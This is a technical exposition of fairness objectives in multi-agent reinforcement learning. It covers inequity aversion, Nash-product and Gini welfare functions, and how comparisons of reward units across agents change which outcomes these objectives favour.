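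The method has another problem with three or more agents, because it uses the lowest difference. Suppose three agents cooperate equally and would each get 3, but the third agent's reward is expressed in units ten times as large, so it is recorded as 0.3. When the first agent sends its reward of 3, it receives a difference of 0 from the second agent and −2.7 from the third. The method therefore penalizes the first agent by 2.7 for exploiting the third, even though all three are doing equally well.

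DRIVE also relies on agents to report their rewards truthfully. A defector that reported its reward of 5 as 0.05 would lose 0.05 instead of 5. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false reports can undermine the method. If the agents had separate owners, an owner could get the same result without an obvious lie by reporting rewards in a different unit.

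## Inequity aversion: penalties for being ahead or behind

DRIVE could penalise an agent for exploiting another even if the two were doing equally well and their rewards were just in different units. Inequity aversion has the same risk because each agent compares its reward with everyone else's. An inequity-averse agent loses reward when it has less than the others and, in most versions, when it has more. The idea comes from economic experiments in which people divided money, so the amounts had a common unit.

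### The Fehr–Schmidt formula

Those experiments had left economists with a puzzle. People exploit their bargaining power in competitive markets, but not when two of them bargain alone. They also free-ride on other people's voluntary contributions. Yet if they can punish free riders, they do so at their own expense, and cooperation becomes stable. In 1999, Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, showed that all of this makes sense if some people care about equity as well as about their own payoff. If $n$ people receive $r_1, \dots, r_n$, person $i$'s utility is

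$$U_i = r_i - \alpha_i\,\text{behind}_i - \beta_i\,\text{ahead}_i.$$

To find $\text{behind}_i$, we add up the gaps to everyone who has more than person $i$ and divide by the number of other people. To find $\text{ahead}_i$, we do the same with everyone who has less:

$$\text{behind}_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j:\, r_j > r_i}(r_j - r_i), \qquad \text{ahead}_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j:\, r_j < r_i}(r_i - r_j).$$

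The weight $\alpha_i$ applies to being behind and $\beta_i$ to being ahead. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) likens the two penalties to envy and guilt. Fehr and Schmidt thought most people mind being behind more than being ahead. They also kept $\beta_i$ below 1, since someone with a weight above 1 would throw away money to reduce their lead.

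With two agents, we can rewrite the utility as $(1-\beta_i)r_i + \beta_i r_j$ when agent $i$ is ahead and $(1+\alpha_i)r_i - \alpha_i r_j$ when it is behind. An agent that is ahead therefore acts like a prosocial agent that puts weight $\beta_i/(1-\beta_i)$ on the other's reward relative to its own, while an agent that is behind gains utility when the other's reward falls.

Suppose both agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma have $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$. Exploiting a cooperator is worth $5 - 0.5 \times 5 = 2.5$, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation, so each agent cooperates if it expects the other to. The same is true for any $\beta$ above 0.4. But cooperating with a defector is worth $0 - 0.5 \times 5 = -2.5$, while defecting against one is worth 1, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium. No choice of weights removes it, and a larger $\alpha$ makes cooperation riskier. This may partly explain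 why inequity aversion failed in the Prisoner's Dilemma of Altmann and colleagues under both the original and the rescaled payoffs.

### Rewards that arrive at different times

In a Markov game, one agent may eat an apple now and another ten steps later. If agents compared only their current rewards, each would look rich for a single step. Hughes and colleagues therefore gave every agent a trace, a running total in which older rewards gradually fade:

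$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\lambda$ is a number the designer chooses to set how fast the trace fades. At each step, agent $i$ receives its own reward minus the two Fehr–Schmidt penalties, with the gaps now calculated from the traces $e^t$ instead of payoffs:

$$u_i^t = r_i^t - \alpha_i\,\text{behind}_i(e^t) - \beta_i\,\text{ahead}_i(e^t).$$

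The trace greatly increases the effect of a small weight. Suppose two agents are level, one of them eats an apple worth 1, and $\gamma\lambda$ is 0.9. Its lead is 1, then 0.9, then 0.81, and so on, which adds up to 10. With $\beta = 0.05$, the penalties total 0.5, ignoring discounting. They total 1 if $\gamma\lambda$ is 0.95, which cancels the apple's value, and 5 if $\gamma\lambda$ is 0.99. An agent can therefore learn to refuse apples even though $\beta$ is far below 1.

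### Envy and guilt in Clean Up and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents in the versions of Clean Up and Harvest that let agents fine each other. They tried a range of weights and got their best results with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$. Selfish agents failed to cooperate in both games.

In Clean Up, a penalty for being ahead (guilt) helped, but a penalty for being behind (envy) did not. When all five agents had the guilt penalty, two of them cleaned the river consistently, and the collective return was much higher than with selfish agents. An agent that is ahead can reduce its lead by cleaning, because apples then grow for the others, and it learns this quickly by trial and error.

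In Harvest, guilt helped only a little. Hughes and colleagues think it is a noisy signal in this game because its effect depends on exactly where the remaining apples are. Envy helped a lot, even when only one of the five agents was envious, because that agent fined others that picked too much. The groups ate many more apples, but the fines destroyed so much reward that their collective return rose far less.

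Guilty agents were easy to exploit, so most of the group had to be guilty for cooperation to last. We can see why by adapting an argument from the paper's appendix. Suppose a defector earns $d$ per step, a cooperator earns $c$, and $x$ of the $n$ agents cooperate. If this continues, the defector's lead over each cooperator grows to $(d-c)/(1-\gamma\lambda)$. In a large group, guilt outweighs the gain from defecting when

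$$\beta\,\frac{x}{n} > 1 - \gamma\lambda.$$

With $\beta = 0.05$ and $\gamma\lambda = 0.97$, more than 60% of the group must cooperate. If $\gamma\lambda$ is below 0.95, guilt is too weak even when everyone else cooperates.

Hughes and colleagues suspected that the penalties helped mainly because of their timing. Overpicking is rewarded at once, but the orchard may not run out until hundreds of steps later, so agents struggle to connect the two. Working out which earlier action caused a later reward is called temporal credit assignment. An inequity penalty arrives soon after the selfish act and can serve as an early warning. When the researchers tested this by delaying the penalties, guilt no longer helped in Clean Up, and envy no longer led to effective policing in Harvest. The result supports their explanation, but it also means that the gains came partly from easier learning, not from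 fairness alone.

They also built small games modelled on the dictator game, in which one person decides how much money to give a stranger and most people give between 10% and 50%. In one, two agents were in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other, and the poorer agent could press a button that removed the richer one's uneaten apples. Envious agents pressed it, although they gained no apples. If the rooms hold 10 and 20 apples and the poorer agent presses at once, its subjective value rises from $10 - 5 \times 10 = -40$ to $10 - 0.05 \times 10 = 9.5$. Pressing leaves the richer agent with fewer apples and the poorer one with no more. The strict form of the Pareto condition rules out harming one agent without helping another, so any welfare function over apples that meets it would score pressing lower than not pressing.

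### Why levels have to be comparable

Summing agents' returns requires their units to be comparable, but not their levels. The Fehr–Schmidt formula requires both because it subtracts one agent's return from another's. The table applies the weights 5 and 0.05 to two agents' returns.

| | Returns | Agent 1's subjective value | Agent 2's subjective value |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 6, 4 | 5.9 | −6 |
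| Agent 2's return doubled | 6, 8 | −4 | 7.9 |
| 3 added to agent 2's return | 6, 7 | 1 | 6.95 |
| 3 added to both returns | 9, 7 | 8.9 | −3 |

In the first row, agent 2 is envious. Doubling agent 2's rewards doesn't change its preferences over outcomes, but it makes agent 1 the envious one instead. In Harvest, this choice of scale would decide which agent has a reason to fine the other.

Adding 3 to agent 2's return has a similar effect, although it would not change how a sum or a prosocial reward ranks the outcomes of a fixed-length episode. Adding 3 to both returns is harmless because each subjective value also rises by 3. Multiplying both returns by the same positive number is also harmless, since both subjective values are multiplied by that number. The formula therefore requires full comparability.

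Adding a constant to one agent's payoffs can also undo cooperation. If we add 2 to all the column agent's payoffs in the earlier example, where both agents have $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$, mutual cooperation gives the row agent 3 and the column agent 5. The row agent values this outcome at $3 - 0.5 \times 2 = 2$. Exploiting the column agent gives them 5 and 2, which the row agent values at $5 - 0.5 \times 3 = 3.5$. The row agent therefore defects against a cooperator, although neither agent's underlying preferences have changed.

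### A change of units in an experiment

Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, studied agents with unequal rewards. In their version of Harvest, five agents got 0.5 per apple and five got 1.5. In the two-agent coin game, they scaled the usual gain of 1 and loss of 2 to 0.5 and 1 for the low-reward agent, and to 1.5 and 3 for the high-reward agent.

Demir and colleagues describe this as an asymmetry between agents, but it is also a change of units. In the coin game, each agent's rewards and penalties are a fixed multiple of the originals. The same is true in their version of Harvest, where apples are the only source of reward because a hit from the beam removes an agent for 25 steps instead of reducing its reward. Selfish agents therefore have the same equilibria as in the equal game.

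When the agents in Harvest were inequity-averse, the low-reward agents fell behind, received large penalties and stopped moving, which left the apples to the high-reward agents. When the researchers used the reward angle of McKee and colleagues instead, the low-reward agents aimed their beams at the high-reward ones because that narrowed the gap.

To correct this, Demir and colleagues rescale each agent's trace to the range it has covered so far in the episode. They subtract the lowest value in that range and divide by the difference between the highest and lowest, so the result is 0 at the agent's worst point so far and 1 at its best.

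They illustrate the idea with two prisoners, one of whom gets five extra years in every outcome because of an earlier conviction. After rescaling, their payoffs are identical. Rescaling a trace this way removes any positive factor multiplying an agent's rewards, so it solves the problem of units in the experiment.

The new method also weighted some agents more than others and let agents pass on estimates of traces they could not see. With all three changes, both agents in the coin game learned to take only their own coins, and the agents in Harvest zapped each other less. The main comparisons made all three changes at once, so they do not show how much the rescaling contributed.

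Rescaling also introduces a new comparison. An agent whose trace has never risen above 1 counts as fully well off when it reaches 1, just like an agent that reaches a personal best of 50. Rescaling the two prisoners' payoffs also hides, by design, the fact that one of them serves five more years than the other.

### Why reward shaping changes the penalties

Potential-based shaping, which adds $\gamma\phi(s') - \phi(s)$ when play moves from state $s$ to $s'$, doesn't change an agent's preferences over policies because almost all the additions cancel over an episode. Inequity penalties computed from reward traces don't cancel this way, because they depend on how the agents compare at every step and a trace weights recent rewards more heavily than old ones.

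Suppose a designer wants agent 2 to find the orchard sooner, and sets $\phi$ to 2 while the agent is there and to 0 otherwise. Let $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.9$, and suppose neither agent eats anything. Agent 2 enters the orchard, waits one step and leaves.

| Agent 2's action | Shaping reward | Agent 2's trace | Agent 1's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enters | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Waits | 0 | 1.8 | 9 |
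| Leaves | −2 | −0.38 | 0.019 |

Agent 2's total return from the environment and the shaping is 0, the same as without shaping. But agent 1 has lost about 19 through envy and guilt, and for two steps it had a reason to fine an agent that had gained nothing. After the last step, agent 2 is envious instead of agent 1.

Even with $\gamma = \lambda = 1$, the shaping shifts the trace by the difference between the current potential and the starting one, which can be nonzero until the episode ends. A designer can avoid the problem by calculating the traces from the original rewards and adding the shaping afterwards.

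### Comparisons in each agent's own units

Agents can apply the Fehr–Schmidt formula without a common unit or a common zero point if each agent follows the method of Mohamed and colleagues and calculates everyone's trace with a model of its own reward.

Suppose the returns of 6 and 4 in the table come from eating 6 and 4 apples. If we double agent 2's reward for an apple, its model doubles the value of agent 1's apples too. Agent 2 then compares its 8 with agent 1's 12, so it is still the envious one, and its subjective value doubles from −6 to $8 - 5 \times 4 = -12$. Agent 1 still compares 6 with 4 and gets 5.9. If we add a constant to each of agent 2's rewards, its model adds the constant to everyone's rewards, so the gaps stay the same. These results assume that the models predict accurately.

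The researchers tested the idea in three games. In Escape Room, at least three of five agents must pull a lever in the same step, each taking a penalty of 1, before anyone at the door can leave and earn 10. Clean Up had five agents and Commons Harvest had seven. Besides inequity aversion, they tried a benevolent preference, which adds the others' average trace, and a version of social value orientation. They tuned each method on a few random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance events in a run, then trained it from scratch on eight seeds they had not used for tuning.

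An agent can use its model to add a social term to its reward, or it can leave its reward alone and use the model to weight each policy update by how well things went for the others. The researchers also tried adding a look-ahead to the traces in the reward, which credits another agent with the reward the observer's critic predicts it will get next. Inequity aversion worked best in the reward with the look-ahead, and benevolence was generally safer in the policy update.

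The table gives their main results for Clean Up, using the settings they chose for high collective return.

| Agents | Collective return | Poorest agent's return |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 | 5 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 |
| Benevolent, own model in the reward | 1,512 | 0 |
| Benevolent, own model in the policy update | 1,286 | 83 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 964 | 96 |
| Inequity-averse, own model with look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 |

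The second and third rows are nearly identical, as we would expect when every agent gets the same reward for an apple.

The last two rows are harder to interpret because the agents with true rewards had no look-ahead. Without it, an agent that has just eaten seems far ahead of one that is cleaning, although apples will soon grow for the cleaner. Agents with a strong aversion to being ahead then stop eating. Mohamed and colleagues report that the look-ahead doubled the collective return of inequity-averse agents that used their own models. Those agents would otherwise have had a lower collective return than the ones with true rewards, so the look-ahead probably explains most of the improvement. Wei and colleagues had a similar reason for applying their fairness formula to expected future returns instead of past rewards.

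The look-ahead failed when agents could see only a small window around themselves. Inequity-averse agents without memory then earned nothing in Clean Up, even though their estimates of others' rewards were as accurate as before. Agents given the true rewards also earned nothing with the look-ahead, compared with 573 apples without it.

### Who paid for cooperation

In the group with the highest collective return in the table, one agent got nothing. The richest member ate about a third of the apples and hardly cleaned, while the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Among the inequity-averse agents with the look-ahead, everyone ate about a fifth of the apples, and the two poorest did about half the cleaning, compared with 40% under an equal split. Their collective return was about 12% below the highest. Mohamed and colleagues also selected settings by Nash welfare, which increases with both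 the total return and how evenly it is shared.

In Commons Harvest, benevolent agents with true rewards raised the collective return from 211 to 657, but one agent took about 560 of that and the poorest got less than 1, compared with 28 in a group of selfish agents. When benevolent agents used their own models in the policy update, they earned 416 in total, and the poorest got about 8, which was still less than in the selfish group. Inequity-averse agents with true rewards fined each other so heavily that their mean collective return was −1,935, although it varied enormously between seeds.

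In Escape Room, the best groups reached the maximum total of 17 per episode, but the same three agents pulled the lever every time and lost 1 each, while the other two left with 10 each. The researchers then had each agent use its own model to estimate everyone's average return over past episodes, and they reduced an agent's gains when it had been ahead. These inequity-averse agents began to share the work of pulling the lever. The poorest agent's return rose from −1 to about 1.3 per episode, but the total fell to about 13 because the agents had no way to agree on whose turn it was. Each pulled the lever on the first step with a probability of about 0.35, so exactly three pulled it only 18% of the time.

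### When two agents value apples at 2

Mohamed and colleagues then tested unequal rewards in Clean Up, giving two of the five agents a reward of 2 per apple instead of 1. They kept the settings they had chosen for equal rewards and again used eight held-out seeds.

No method divided the apples according to how much the agents valued them. The two high-value agents ate about as many apples as the other three and ended with about twice the return. This happened even with agents that saw the true rewards. Those agents left slightly more of the cleaning to agents with low-value apples, but the difference was small compared with the variation between seeds.

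The poorest agent was better off under every preference when the agents used their own models. Its return was 101 instead of 1 under benevolence, 121 instead of 16 under social value orientation, and 224 instead of 117 under inequity aversion. With inequity aversion and the look-ahead, the agents ate nearly equal numbers of apples on every seed. We would expect this from the invariance to units, because an agent that values apples at 2 counts everyone's apples at 2, so it falls behind only when it eats fewer apples than the others.

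The test doesn't show that using one's own values is harmless, because the agents that could see the difference in values didn't act on it. The settings were chosen for agents with equal rewards, which favoured a weak penalty for being ahead. Mohamed and colleagues say a better test would give agents with true rewards a strong penalty, so they have a reason to respond to the difference.

### Equal apples or equal utility

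Whether the agents should have responded to the difference is a separate question. Suppose the five agents share 300 apples.

| Division | Each agent with value 1 | Each agent with value 2 | Sum of returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal apples | 60 apples, return 60 | 60 apples, return 120 | 420 |
| Equal returns | 75 apples, return 75 | 37.5 apples, return 75 | 375 |
| Largest sum | 0 apples, return 0 | 150 apples, return 300 | 600 |

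If the factor of 2 only reflects a choice of units, equal apples is the best of these targets, because the other two divisions depend on that choice. If it means that two agents really enjoy apples twice as much, somebody has compared the agents' utilities, and choosing between the targets becomes an ethical question. Maximising the sum gives all the apples to the agents that enjoy them most, while equalising returns gives more to those that enjoy them least.

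In Sen's example, a disabled person gets less utility than others from the same income. Equalizing returns looks attractive here because that person would receive more. But the same rule would give extra apples to someone who was merely hard to please, and the reward function would look the same in both cases. Dividing the apples equally avoids having to tell these cases apart, but gives the disabled person no compensation. Comparing each agent's return with what it would have earned in another's place leads towards equal apples if apples are the only good.

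That question assumes that other agents have the same tastes. Robbins objected that nobody can observe another person's satisfaction, and these agents don't try to. Mohamed and colleagues compare the agents to people who understand others by imagining themselves in the same position. Psychologists have found that people who do this tend to overestimate how much others share their preferences. Mohamed and colleagues also acknowledge that the method cannot handle agents whose rewards come from different events. They suggest that an agent could start from its own model and correct it by watching what others choose.

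When there is more than one good, the assumption can lead agents to prefer an allocation that gives them all lower returns. Suppose one agent values each apple at 2 and each pear at 1, another values each pear at 2 and each apple at 1, and there are 30 of each fruit. If each agent gets all of its favourite fruit, each has a return of 60. But each values the other's fruit at only 30, so both believe they are ahead by 30 and incur a guilt penalty of $30\beta$. If they split each fruit equally, both get 45 and neither sees a gap. With $\beta$ above 0.5, both agents therefore prefer the equal split, although it lowers both their returns.

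## Objectives for agents without a common unit

An agent that judges others by its own rewards needs no common unit, but it may misjudge what they want. A designer who knows what every agent wants, but not how their units compare, can look for an objective that picks the same outcome whatever units the agents use. We can compare the candidate objectives on one set of returns.

| Outcome | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
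|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 10 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

Agent 1 prefers A, agent 2 prefers B, and both put C last. Their returns sum to 12 for A and 14 for B. If we triple agent 1's returns, which doesn't change its preferences, the sums become 32 and 22, so A has the higher sum instead of B.

### The Nash product and its baseline

The Nash product multiplies the agents' gains over a fixed baseline outcome. With C as the baseline, the product is $10 \times 2 = 20$ for A and $4 \times 10 = 40$ for B. Tripling agent 1's returns triples both products. Adding a constant to them changes neither product, because agent 1's return from C rises by the same constant. B therefore has the larger product in any units, which is why Shilov and colleagues use the Nash product in their version of the price of anarchy.

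The Nash product still trades one agent's gain against another's, but it weighs proportional changes in those gains. Replacing A with B cuts agent 1's gain to 40% and multiplies agent 2's by five, so the product doubles. Treating equal proportions as equally important is a judgement about the agents, and a designer can make a different one by raising the gains to different powers. If we square agent 1's gain, A scores 200 and B scores 160, and A again ranks higher whatever units we use for each agent.

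The choice of baseline can also change the winner. Suppose agent 1 can get 3.5 without an agreement and agent 2 can get nothing, so the baseline is (3.5, 0). A's product is then $6.5 \times 2 = 13$ and B's is $0.5 \times 10 = 5$. A wins because B gives agent 1 only 0.5 more than it could get without an agreement.

The product is not a sensible objective when agents lose relative to the baseline. With a baseline of (5, 5), C would have the highest product, because both agents lose 5 and $(-5) \times (-5) = 25$. Shilov and colleagues therefore assume that every other outcome gives every agent a gain. If that isn't true, the designer has to discard the outcomes that leave someone worse off, which with a baseline of (5, 5) would be every outcome in the table.

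In their guide for engineers, Shilov and colleagues apply the Nash product to irrigation. A planner knows that farmers benefit from water but cannot compare how much, because they grow different crops on different land. If farmer $i$ has water rights $c_i$ and gets an amount $x_i$, worth an unknown $q_i$ per unit, the planner maximises

$$\prod_i (q_i x_i)^{c_i}.$$

Each $q_i$ multiplies the product by the same number for every allocation, so it doesn't affect which allocation is best. The farmers get water in proportion to their rights. With 80 units of water and rights of 3 and 1, they get 60 and 20. Maximising the sum of the $q_i x_i$ would instead give all the water to the farmer with the higher $q_i$. Many places already divide water in proportion to rights, and this argument justifies doing so without comparing the farmers' benefits.

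The baseline here is receiving no water, and it leaves out what each farmer has already spent that season. Subtracting those costs would change the allocation. If two farmers with equal rights value each unit of water at 1, and the first has already spent 20, the planner would maximise $(x_1 - 20)\,x_2$, which gives the first farmer 50 units instead of 40. For a road network, Shilov and colleagues suggest using the traffic that would occur without any control as the baseline. Every driver then gains from an acceptable plan, but drivers who were already doing well keep their advantage.

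### A Nash measure that depends on units

Mohamed and colleagues used a modified Nash product to select and evaluate their agents. If $\bar R_i$ is agent $i$'s average return over many episodes, their measure for $N$ agents is

$$\exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\bigl(1 + [\bar R_i + c]_+\bigr)\Bigr) - 1,$$

where $[z]_+$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The constant $c$ is 5 in Escape Room, where an agent can lose at most 5 in an episode, and 0 in the other games.

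Without the 1 inside the logarithm, the measure would take its lowest value whenever one agent earns nothing, however well the others do. But the 1 makes the measure depend on units. With $c = 0$, it ranks outcomes by the product of the $1 + \bar R_i$, which is $11 \times 3 = 33$ for A and $5 \times 11 = 55$ for B. If we divide agent 2's returns by 5, the products become $11 \times 1.4 = 15.4$ and $5 \times 3 = 15$, so A now ranks above B. The ranking can change because the 1 acts as a baseline return of −1 that stays fixed when the units change, whereas the return from an actual baseline outcome would change with them.

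This does little harm in their main experiments, where every agent gets 1 for an apple and returns are often in the hundreds. In Clean Up, the group with the highest collective return averaged about 300 apples per agent but had a Nash measure of only 70, because one agent got nothing. The inequity-averse group with the look-ahead had a Nash measure of 270, equal to its average return. In Commons Harvest, a control group whose agents ignored each other's outcomes had the highest Nash measure, so a high value there is not evidence of concern for others.

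### Putting every agent on a scale from 0 to 1

Range normalisation sets each agent's worst outcome to 0 and its best to 1, then adds the results. Agent 1's values for A and B become 1 and 0.4, and agent 2's become 0.2 and 1, so B has the higher total, 1.4 to 1.2. Multiplying an agent's returns by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't affect the totals, because the normalisation undoes it.

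Economists call this rule relative utilitarianism. Karni and Weymark (2023), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, derive it by adding an impartiality axiom to Harsanyi's premises about consistency and unanimity. They measure how strongly an agent prefers one lottery to another by the difference in their normalised utilities. Agent 1's preference for A over B has a strength of 0.6, which means switching from B to A is worth as much to it as a 60-percentage-point rise in its chance of getting its best outcome rather than its worst. They require two conditions besides Harsanyi's premises.

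- For each agent, there is some pair of lotteries between which it has a preference and everyone else is indifferent.
- If two agents disagree about a pair of lotteries with equal strength and everyone else is indifferent, the designer is indifferent too.

Harsanyi's theorem gives a weighted sum of the normalised utilities, with positive weights $w_i$. Karni and Weymark show that for any two agents $j$ and $k$, there are two lotteries such that $j$ prefers the first by $d$ in normalised utility, $k$ prefers the second by the same amount, and everyone else is indifferent. The designer must also be indifferent between them, so $w_j d = w_k d$ and the weights are equal.

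The impartiality axiom assumes that equal strengths, measured this way, deserve equal consideration. Karni and Weymark call this a normative judgement, and they think it implausible that people are in fact equally sensitive. If one person feels everything more intensely than another, Karni and Weymark treat the difference as irrelevant to the decision. A designer could accept the axiom for voters on a committee, who are supposed to have equal influence. It is harder to accept if one agent's best and worst outcomes are slightly different lunches, while the other's are life and death.

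The rule also depends on which outcomes are on the list. Suppose we add an outcome D with returns of (10, −30). Nobody would choose D, since A is just as good for agent 1 and much better for agent 2. But with D added, agent 2's returns range from −30 to 10, so its values for A and B become 0.8 and 1. A now wins by 1.8 to 1.4. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that an added alternative can reverse a ranking and call this arguably unsatisfactory.

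In a Markov game, the outcomes are policies, and the worst possible policy may be absurd. In versions of Harvest with fines, the other agents could spend the whole episode fining one agent, and its worst return would then depend on how large the designer made the fine. To find an agent's best return, the designer would have to train the whole group to serve that agent. If that training went poorly, the agent's range of returns would look too narrow, and normalizing by it would give the agent too much weight.

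The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is less sensitive to terrible outcomes. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) lists it among the usual ways to settle a bargain. It gives each agent the same fraction of its largest possible gain over the baseline and makes that fraction as high as possible. With C as the baseline, each agent could gain up to 10. A lottery with a 3/7 chance of A and a 4/7 chance of B gives each an expected return of about 6.6, or 66% of its best. Adding D doesn't change the result, because both best returns stay at 10, but adding an option that raised one agent's best return could.

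### Max-min and the generalised Gini

Under max-min, B is better than A, since the lower return is 4 in B and 2 in A. Max-min requires return levels to be comparable across agents, because adding 10 to all of agent 2's returns switches the choice to A.

The generalised Gini welfare function is less extreme. It sorts the agents' returns from lowest to highest and adds them with decreasing weights:

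$$W(u) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, u_i^{\uparrow}, \qquad w_1 > w_2 > \dots > w_N > 0,$$

where $u_1^{\uparrow}$ is the lowest return. With weights of 2 and 1, A scores $2 \times 2 + 10 = 14$ and B scores $2 \times 4 + 10 = 18$. Nearly equal weights bring the function close to the sum, and putting almost all the weight on the lowest return brings it close to max-min. For two agents, it equals $(w_1 + w_2)$ times the mean minus $(w_1 - w_2)/2$ times the gap between them. It therefore belongs to the family that requires full comparability.

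The table shows which outcome each objective picks after each change. The change of zero point also applies to C, which the Nash product always uses as its baseline.

| Objective | As given | Agent 1's returns × 3 | Agent 2's returns × 5 | 10 added to agent 2's returns | D available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | B | A | B | B | B |
| Max-min | B | B | A | A | B |
| Gini with weights 2 and 1 | B | A | B | A | B |
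| Nash product | B | B | B | B | B |
| Sum of 0–1 values | B | B | B | B | A |

The Nash product looks best here only because the baseline stays fixed. If we had also changed the baseline to (3.5, 0) in the original units, A would have had the highest Nash product.

A baseline can also reduce what max-min requires. If we compare the agents' gains over C instead of their returns, adding 10 to agent 2's returns has no effect, because its return from C also rises by 10. Max-min over gains therefore needs comparable units but not comparable levels. Stastny and colleagues define the egalitarian welfare function this way.

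### Why the best action depends on past rewards

A practical advantage of maximising a sum of returns is that an agent can ignore what it has already earned. Past rewards add the same amount to every future total, so they don't affect which action is best. They can affect it under the Gini function, max-min or the Nash product.

Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with one decision left, where an action can add 1 to either the first return or the second. They use a Gini function that gives the smaller return a weight of 2 and the larger a weight of 1. If the returns so far are (10, 2), adding 1 to the second return is better, because (10, 3) scores 16 and (11, 2) scores 15. If the returns so far are (2, 10), adding 1 to the first is better. The environment is in the same state both times, so a policy that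 depends only on that state cannot choose correctly in both cases.

The remedy is to add the rewards accrued so far, $R = (R_1, \dots, R_N)$, to the state. A step that brings rewards $r$ then counts as

$$W(R + r) - W(R).$$

Over an episode, the intermediate terms cancel and these differences sum to $W$ of the final returns minus $W(0)$. Standard learning algorithms can maximise this total, but the state must include one extra number per agent, and the policy must learn how to act for many different histories. If the agents act separately, each also needs access to the rewards the others have received so far.

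Siddique and colleagues studied one policy serving several objectives rather than several learners, but the calculation is the same. They started with a policy $\pi$ that standard training had produced to maximise the total. They then trained a separate network to estimate $Q(s, R, a)$, the Gini welfare that follows from action $a$, and used it to adjust the policy's probabilities:

$$\pi'(a \mid s, R) \propto \pi(a \mid s)\,\exp\bigl(Q(s, R, a)/\beta\bigr).$$

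A smaller $\beta$ moves the policy further towards fairness. In a simulation of sea otters and the abalone they eat, the adjusted policies kept the two population densities closer together than policies trained on their sum, and usually closer than policies trained on the Gini function directly. Choosing a Gini function assumes, rather than shows, that a predator and its prey ought to have equal densities.

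The results were weaker in a game with four crops. A policy trained with the common algorithm PPO earned a total reward of 700, almost all from one crop. The adjustment raised the total to 804, but the lowest crop's reward rose only from 0.01 to 0.03. Training PPO on the Gini function instead lowered the total to 483 but raised the lowest crop's reward to 52. With two other algorithms, training on the Gini function left the lowest crop's reward close to zero, so a fair objective doesn't guarantee that a learner will find a fair policy.

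*Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, 2025) uses accrued rewards with several self-interested learners. In one example, two players repeatedly choose between a movie and a ballet and get nothing if they choose differently. If both choose the movie, the first player gets 2 and the second gets 1, and the ballet reverses these rewards. Whoever moves first gets their favourite, because the other does best by following. A mediator decides who leads each round and tries to maximise the lower of the two returns, so the players should take turns leading. It keeps track of past rewards, which also lets it give the lead again to an agent that used it fairly.

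Under max-min, whether the players should take turns depends on the units. If we double the second player's payoffs, the movie gives (2, 2) and the ballet gives (1, 4). Max-min then favours going to the movie every time, since alternating would give the first player only 1.5 per round. The Nash product, with not meeting as the baseline, favours equal turns under either set of payoffs.

### Averaging before or after applying the welfare function

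When chance affects the outcome, a designer can average each agent's returns and then apply the welfare function, or apply the function to each possible outcome and then average the results. The order makes no difference for a weighted sum, but it can reverse the decision for other objectives.

A fair coin toss between A and B gives the agents expected returns of 7 and 6. The Nash product of these returns is 42, higher than B's 40, but the average of A's and B's Nash products is only 30. A designer who averages the returns before multiplying them therefore tosses the coin, while one who averages the products picks B.

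Both approaches have a drawback. A designer who averages the returns first would rather have B if the coin lands on A, so the plan works only if the designer commits to it in advance. A designer who averages the products can choose an outcome that is worse for every agent. Suppose a new outcome E gives the agents 6 and 5.5 for certain. Its product is 33, so this designer ranks it above the coin toss, whose average product is 30, although both agents prefer the coin toss. Harsanyi's theorem shows that only a weighted sum satisfies both his consistency premise for the designer and his unanimity premise, so any other objective must have some fault of this kind.

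Siddique and colleagues say that fairness requires applying the welfare function to expected returns. But their proof relies on the cancelling differences and shows that their method maximises the expected welfare of the final returns. They treat the two as equivalent, which is true only if the final returns don't depend on chance. Because the Gini function is concave, expected welfare is never higher than the welfare of expected returns, so training on expected welfare raises a lower bound on the stated goal. In their tests, they averaged the returns over 100 runs before applying the welfare function.

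The order of averaging and computing the measure also determines whether taking turns counts as fair. When three agents in Escape Room get returns of −1 and two get 10, Mohamed and colleagues' measure is about 7.0. If the agents rotated the roles perfectly, each would average 3.4, and the measure would be 8.4. Mohamed and colleagues average each agent's return over many episodes first, so rotation raises their measure. Computing the measure for each episode and then averaging would give about 7.0 whether or not the agents took turns.

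### Agents trained on different welfare functions

So far, one designer has chosen the objective for every agent. Stastny and colleagues considered what happens when two companies train agents separately and the agents then have to deal with each other. The companies may have chosen different welfare functions, each of them reasonable. The researchers call this normative disagreement.

A simple example is a game in which two agents each choose between two concerts. If both choose Bach, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each, and if they choose differently, they get nothing. The sum favours Bach, by 5 to 4, while max-min favours Stravinsky, by 2 to 1. The Nash product is 4 for either concert, but 4.5 for a fair coin toss between them if we average each agent's returns before multiplying. If one agent maximises the sum and the other follows max-min, they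 go to different concerts and get nothing, although neither is trying to exploit the other.

Companies that both choose the sum can still fail in the same way if they use different units. A company that triples the second agent's payoffs would calculate $4 + 3 = 7$ for Bach and $2 + 6 = 8$ for Stravinsky. Its agent would choose Stravinsky while the other company's agent chose Bach.

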